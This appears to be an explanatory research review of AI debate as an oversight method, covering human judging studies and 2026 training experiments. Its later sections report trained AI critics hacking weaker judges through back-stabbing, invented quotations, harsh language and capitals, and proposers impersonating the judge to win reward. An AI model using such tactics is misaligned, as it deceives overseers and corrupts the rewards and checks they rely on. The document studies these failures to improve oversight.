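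| The honest debater didn't respond to the other side | 21% |
| The question depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% |

Judges got only about 25 debates wrong, so 21% is about five debates. Also, that label counts honest debaters who failed to respond, rather than dishonest ones who dodged. The researchers labelled only the wrong verdicts, so the table doesn't show how often the same problems occurred in debates that the honest side won, and it can't be used to measure how much evasion affects the result.

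The judges also rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments. Human debaters averaged 2.5 out of 5, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which debated in a separate part of the study, averaged 1.6. These ratings are the study's most direct measure of evasion, but evasion that a judge didn't notice wouldn't have lowered them.

Some of the mistakes look easy to prevent. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the honest debater had no chance to reply. The judge in the Alaska and Bali example would have made this mistake by stopping before the last objection. Michael and colleagues suggested requiring another round after the first one and after any change of mind.

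Punishing liars was harder to get right. The OpenAI team had told judges to rule against a debater if there was compelling evidence that they had lied. Michael and colleagues instead asked judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, because honest debaters also make mistakes. The judges still usually ruled against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. This led to wrong verdicts when an honest debater misread the story, or when a dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. At least one debater on the honest side lied on purpose, thinking it would help them win.

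### What a verified quotation can't settle

Verified quotations stop debaters from inventing evidence, but a debater can still draw a false conclusion from a real quotation. One story that Parrish and colleagues used is about people trapped on an alien ship. The ship explains that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending a wrong answer quoted this accurately and argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, because they typically want their captives unharmed, although the story has no bounty hunters in it.

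A judge who can't read the story can't check whether something is missing from it. The writer on the other side had a better reply, which was to quote the ship's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you." This reply accepts the first quotation but disputes what it implies, as Barnes and Christiano's meta-question allows. It worked here because the story contained a sentence explaining the aliens' motives.

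A debater can also mislead by leaving out a passage. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters combined (402 characters against 362), but judges were less accurate after consultancies. In 52% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In a debate, the honest side can quote that evidence without waiting for the judge to ask. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story, so judges weren't reading most of it through quotes.

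It's still unclear how much the arguments helped. Parrish and colleagues found that quotations alone made people more accurate, but Michael and colleagues didn't test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may have come from having two people with opposite goals choose the quotations. Such a choice wouldn't help in the debate about the ice cube, where there was no text to quote.

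### Persuasive or misleading?

A speaker who gets a judge to accept an answer has persuaded the judge, and has also misled them if the answer is false. Michael and colleagues' consultancies show why this difference matters. The figure below for honest human consultants is estimated from overall accuracy, assuming half the consultants were honest.

| Consultant | Judge accepts a correct answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer |
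|---|---|---|
| Human | About 88% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% |

Judges sided with human consultants about 64% of the time and with GPT-4 about 44% of the time, but the humans were also three times as likely to mislead them. Judges could tell truth from falsehood more easily with GPT-4 because it was so bad at defending wrong answers. Measuring only how often each consultant persuaded the judge would not have shown this.

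Debate is supposed to make persuasive speakers useful, because each can expose the other. In Michael and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled people lowered judges' accuracy in consultancy from 80% to 74% but raised it in debate from 78% to 84%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested stronger AI debaters on questions from the same collection. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. These results are encouraging, but 60% is a much easier baseline to beat than consultancy, so the improvement isn't comparable with debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy in Michael and colleagues' study.

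Judges can also be confident and wrong. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges who were at least 95% confident after a debate between people were right 88% of the time. So judges' confidence won't reliably identify the debates in which someone has misled them.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges assessed answers to questions about unfamiliar science fiction stories, a subject on which people don't usually have strong opinions. Before 91% of the sessions, the judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. The researchers warned that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or with judges who already believed one side.

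*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges with different beliefs about COVID-19. The researchers started with claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, used a language model to help filter them, and picked 121 difficult ones by hand. They compared AI debate with consultancy and concluded that debate helped judges assess the claims. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also found that people can correct their judgments after a debate.

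Higher accuracy on such questions doesn't necessarily mean that judges noticed a misleading argument. A judge who already disbelieves a false claim can reject a misleading argument for it without finding the flaw. Judges who start with the wrong answer are more informative, because they have to change their minds to answer correctly. But a good argument from the honest side may persuade them without their noticing what the dishonest side did.

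### What assigned sides and known answers leave out

In the reading experiments, the researchers chose which wrong answer the dishonest side had to defend. An AI system that can choose its own answer could look for the falsehood easiest to defend. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the honest program won less often when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. Experiments that assign a wrong answer may therefore make debate look safer than it is.

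The human debaters in these studies may also not have found the best dishonest tactics. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their judges may have done well partly because dishonest debaters made mistakes or gave up too easily. The judges' 84% accuracy is an average over the tactics these debaters tried. Debate training rewards an AI system for finding the most effective tactic, and judges may be much less accurate against it.

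Using short stories limits what a dishonest debater can do, because both sides can read the whole text and the honest one can often find a sentence that supports the right answer. Debates that average fewer than three rounds also give a dishonest debater little opportunity to change a word's meaning between rounds. An obfuscated argument would be hard to build around a question that careful readers can answer from one story.

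Researchers also need to know the right answers to score the judges. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which every careful reader had agreed, and Parrish and colleagues removed questions that seemed ambiguous. These choices make the accuracy figures meaningful, but they exclude many of the questions on which equivocation would be easiest. Parrish and colleagues noticed that the arguments for the two answers seemed more evenly matched when a question was about something more subjective, such as a story's mood.

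None of these reading experiments changed one tactic while keeping everything else the same. Rogers and Norton did this by giving the same answer to different questions, and a similar test would work for debate. Researchers could write two versions of a transcript, one in which the dishonest debater answers a question and one in which she dodges it, and compare judges' verdicts. A third version, in which the honest debater points out the dodge, would show how much judges rely on someone else to spot evasion.

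## What tactics do AI systems learn when trained to win debates?

Training experiments are the best evidence about which tactics the rules encourage, because training reinforces whatever wins. But all the experiments below used AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people. A critic that wins by writing in capital letters exploits a weakness in one language model, and a human judge might just find it annoying. Still, under the 2018 proposal, a model was already expected to judge most of the debates. The blog post that accompanied *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that developers will use their current AI systems to judge the next generation during training, and tricks that work only on language models matter a great deal for that purpose.

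Early training experiments resembled the human ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used the same collection of stories as the reading experiments and assigned each debater one of two answers to defend, which was wrong half of the time. Training the debaters made the judge more accurate. But a debater that must defend an assigned answer can't learn to give a better one. In 2026, two teams let the proposer choose its own answer and measured whether training improved it.

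### A critic that agreed first and attacked later

In a July 2026 experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, as both proposer and critic. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, in the main runs and the Qwen model in others.

The researchers tried two protocols. In the two-turn version, the proposer gives a solution, the critic responds and the judge decides whether to accept the solution. In the four-turn version, the proposer then rebuts the critic and the critic responds again, so the critic has the last word in both. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the true answers.

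The proposer's accuracy on new questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate produced higher accuracy than training without a critic and lower accuracy than training on true answers, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the runs ended with similar accuracy, because that judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start and a critic could help little.

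After the first 50 steps of the four-turn run, the Llama judge agreed with the true answers much less often, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The Qwen judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof, whether or not it contained a mistake. In four-turn debates, it also learned to say at first that the solution looked correct and then denounce it in the last turn, which the researchers called a "back-stab". This tactic exploits the order of turns, because the proposer's only rebuttal comes right after the critic has agreed, when there is nothing to rebut.

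These results come from a single random seed, so the differences in accuracy between the protocols could be partly luck. The researchers also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the baseline without a critic. The evidence for the critic's behaviour is better, because the behaviour appeared with both judges. The researchers also published full transcripts for 20 randomly chosen questions at six points in training.

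### How can answers improve while verdicts get worse?

Suppose early in training a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%. But a correct solution is now six times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the proposer still gains by being right.

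Arcadia Alignment, a group that researches AI debate, also says the proposer can improve even if the judge doesn't become more accurate, as long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average. In the Qwen experiment, the training method compared each solution with other attempts at the same question, so a judge that was equally harsh on all of them did no damage.

In the example, however, the gap between correct and wrong solutions has halved, from 50 percentage points to 25, so the reward is a weaker guide to correctness. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward and the proposer learns nothing.

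### A stronger proposer and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported a larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic. The judge, which they didn't train, was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below this and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

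The judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was right, and the proposer and critic split the reward in proportion to the votes. If six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced its reward if it wrote more.

| How the proposer trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
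|---|---|
| On the judge's verdicts, without a critic | 72.6% |
| On the judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% |
| On the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. The gain is only about two percentage points, and the statistical analysis overstates its certainty because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

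The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without a critic the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

When trained without a critic, the proposer learned to write the judge's opinion for it. About 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or the absent critic 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

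In one published example, a proposer gave a wrong answer to a math problem and filled the rest of its solution with imaginary comments from the critic and the judge approving its logic. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. In the problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, in numerical order, and a secretary types them from the top of the pile. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible combinations of those letters. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter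 9, which gives 704 orders in all.

With a real critic, the proposer didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or hadn't justified, which persuaded the judge. It also objected to ambiguous wording in the problems, which sometimes won it a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

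Critics were prompted either to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way because the reward had overridden the instruction to be honest.

### Why did one critic fool its judge more than the other?

In both the Qwen and DeepMind experiments, a critic with plenty of space to write hacked the judge. The Qwen critic, which could write up to 768 tokens (more than 500 words) per turn, increasingly fooled the judge. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, which had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies, won on almost every problem and caused the proposer's accuracy to collapse. DeepMind then limited the critic to 150 words per turn in its main runs, where the critic kept the judge reliable.

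The two papers also emphasise different errors. Without a critic, DeepMind's judge accepted too many wrong answers, while the Qwen critic made its judge reject too many right ones. A critic can make a judge accept fewer wrong answers but also reject too many right ones, and whether this counts as more or less hacking depends partly on what the judge is compared with. DeepMind claims that its judge did better with a critic than without one.

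*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* offers another explanation: the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real mistakes to find and has to mislead the judge to win. DeepMind used harder problems, so its critic could win more often by pointing out real mistakes.

The judge's ability probably matters too. DeepMind ran some debates with a judge that couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. In two-turn debates, this judge was much less reliable than the normal one, and the critic mostly bluffed. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters. Nobody has repeated the Qwen experiment with a 100-word limit or harder problems, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

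### When does another round help?

DeepMind also let the proposer answer the critic in a third turn. With the handicapped judge, this made the verdicts more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level of two-turn debates with the normal judge. The proposer learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic of dishonesty in its rebuttals, but the judge paid more attention to mathematical details. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, DeepMind found no benefit from a rebuttal.

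Arcadia Alignment studied extra debate rounds without training any models. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge estimated the chance that the solution was right in each debate. Selecting the solutions with the highest estimates imitates the effect of rewarding the proposer, and selecting the critiques that lead to the lowest estimates imitates the effect of rewarding the critic. Each question required more than 52,000 responses and cost about $500, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions.

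On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critique fixed this, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting the most effective critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

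This seems to contradict DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which training with an untrained critic did no better than training without one. The researchers concluded that the critic had to train alongside the proposer. The results differ possibly because Arcadia's method selects solutions to one question at a time, whereas a proposer in training can discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. An untrained critic never learns to expose that trick. In a separate test with a smaller set of problems, DeepMind found that the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical ability did.

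A critique can also win without being accurate. In one of Arcadia's sample debates, a program used a wrong formula to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point on a branching path. One critique checked several small cases and found that the formula seemed to work in all of them, but still insisted that it must be wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. When another critique tested the formula on a starting point with one neighbour on each side, and claimed that the true average was 4 while the formula gave 6, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

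The correct average is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four moves on average. The critic was right that the formula fails in this case, but its own figure was also wrong. The judge had to give a one-word verdict, so it had no chance to work out the sum.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested eight combinations of models and tasks, again without training. They used the format of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which the critic can agree with the proposer. In five combinations, the judge was 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate than when it heard only from the proposer. In the other three, there was no clear difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge could check the critic's claims. Weaker judges tended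 to summarise the arguments without checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check.

Even the better judges may mostly have relied on the critic. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (a measure of how often it recognises each kind of solution) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is probably because the questions a critic gets wrong are harder. But Elasky and colleagues thought that much of the benefit of debate came from the critic's better judgment, which the judge largely accepted without scrutiny.

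They found that rebuttals added almost nothing. A commenter objected that their method wasn't adversarial debate and sounded more like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with a helper. That difference may explain the result. Arcadia's prompts forbade the critic to concede, and DeepMind's critic could earn a reward only by attacking, so a rebuttal could expose unfounded criticism. A critic that is free to agree has less reason to make such criticism.

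### Do these tactics resemble the ones people used?

OpenAI's human debaters avoided questions, misled judges with true statements and changed what their words meant. The AI debaters' invented quotations and capital letters were cruder, but some of what they did was similar to evasion and misleading framing.

The back-stab is a kind of evasion, because the critic avoids the argument until the proposer can't reply. DeepMind published a vaguer criticism of a correct solution. The critic asked the judge to look carefully at how the proposer had differentiated a function, but never said that the calculation was wrong. The proposer defended the calculation, and the judge accepted the solution. Like the stalling questions about uneven ice, the critic's request suggested a problem without making a claim that anyone could refute. But one of DeepMind's two prompts for critics told them to do this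 if they couldn't find an error, so the critic may not have learned the tactic from training.

The critics' complaints about incomplete reasoning resemble misleading implications. A solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer, so "the proposer didn't justify this step" may be true and still lead the judge to a false conclusion. The Qwen critic also changed the framework when it complained that solutions weren't complete proofs. It got the judge to consider whether the proof was thorough enough instead of whether the answer was right, which was what mattered.

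None of the published accounts describes a debater using one term in two senses. DeepMind's critic did exploit ambiguity in the problems, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex, but this is a dispute about the original question. OpenAI's question-definer could have settled it. In one transcript, the critic falsely claimed that a correct solution applied a rule about geometric sequences inconsistently. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the claim.

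The absence of equivocation means little, because none of the researchers reported looking for it and the debates left little room for it. Terms in competition mathematics usually have exact definitions, and a critic that speaks only once can't change a term's meaning between turns. The DeepMind researchers used a partly automated analysis to describe what the models had learned, and acknowledged that they didn't fully understand which kinds of hacking are prevented by debate. None of the researchers reported how often debaters in either training experiment dodged a point or misled the judge with a true statement.

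### Restraining the critic

Word limits are the only proposed restraint on a critic that either team reports testing in training. DeepMind got similar accuracy with all three limits, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated the game. A short critique can be enough to expose an error. In one debate, the critic needed fewer than 100 words to show that the proposer's minimum depended on a value the variables could never reach.

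Subtler errors may take longer to explain, and the researchers accept that the length limits could exclude real objections as well as bluster. OpenAI's debaters had a similar problem when they had to define a term and make an argument in 250 characters. The same limits may do more harm in subjects other than mathematics, because mathematics has compact notation for exact claims.

A word limit also doesn't remove the advantage of speaking second. The critic reads the solution before writing, so it can choose the best attack on it, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. The critic can't go first because it needs a solution to criticise, but the rules can change who speaks last.

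The Qwen researchers suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic couldn't tailor its last attack to the rebuttal. The critic could still back-stab by agreeing at first and attacking at the end, and the proposer would have to guess what was coming. Elasky and colleagues used simultaneous rebuttals but didn't train the debaters, so their results don't show whether this would prevent trained debaters from back-stabbing.

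Competitive policy debate bars new arguments in the final speeches. This rule deals more directly with the back-stab, in which a critic agrees at first and attacks at the end. The judge would have to disregard the attack because the critic had raised no earlier objection to develop. Training would then probably reward critics for mentioning many possible problems at the start and choosing one to develop later. The judge would also have to recognise which arguments were new, and a judge that can be swayed by harsh language may not apply the rule reliably. With recursion payments, the judge would not have to make that decision, because the proposer could pay for another turn.

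The Qwen researchers also suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a criticism was unfounded. If the same judge decides whether a criticism was unfounded, the critic can try to fool the judge about that too, and the proposer has a reason to call every criticism unfounded.

Where developers know the right answers, they could reward honest criticism directly, but a DeepMind test suggests this may not be easy. The researchers trained a critic on fixed solutions and rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict instead of the judge's, so it could recognise mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggested that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard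 to persuade.

Changing the critic's reward for agreeing may work better. Under DeepMind's rules, a critic that concedes can expect almost no reward, so a bluff with even a 10% chance of success is worth trying. Elasky and colleagues plan to test a game in which one side wins and the other loses if they disagree. If they agree, both get nothing, or a penalty if they are both wrong. If a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, a critic that sees a correct solution should bluff only if it expects to fool the judge more than half of the time. But penalizing shared mistakes requires discovering them, which is hard when the judge doesn't know the answer.

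### Does it matter if the critic lies?

DeepMind's researchers think it mostly doesn't matter if the critic learns to mislead, because they keep only the proposer's first response after training. In the post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts. If the critic lies and the proposer still learns to give correct answers, they consider the protocol to be working as intended.

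Their rules also leave the critic no honest way to win when the solution is correct, because the critic is then rewarded only if the judge makes a mistake. In the 2018 game, both debaters could argue for the truth. A critic that learns to lie under their rules therefore doesn't show that lying beats honesty in debate generally. It is more relevant whether an honest proposer can still convince the judge when the critic lies.

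In one of DeepMind's tests, researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead a handicapped judge. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed it. But the proposer learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems correctly, and its peak accuracy was about the same as in debates with ordinary prompts.

The collapse in DeepMind's runs without word limits shows that this tolerance is limited. When the critic could win almost every debate by hacking the judge, the proposer stopped learning to be right. The critic's honesty may not matter to a developer who uses only the proposer's answers, but it does matter whether the critic's dishonesty succeeds. The researchers say that the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence".

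The model also keeps what it learned from writing the critic's messages after those messages are discarded. The proposer and the critic are the same model with different prompts, so the deployed model has been rewarded for bluffing. DeepMind warns in its post that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests might become more willing to misbehave in general. Rewards for inventing quotations could have a similar effect. The published results wouldn't reveal this because they measure the accuracy of the proposer's answers. Training two separate models would avoid the problem but would double the memory required.

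The case for tolerating a dishonest critic is also weaker if developers use debate after training. The post suggests that they could occasionally run a full debate on a deployed system's work to catch undesirable behaviour. The critic's messages would then matter outside training, and whoever investigated its accusations would need to know which ones it had made up.
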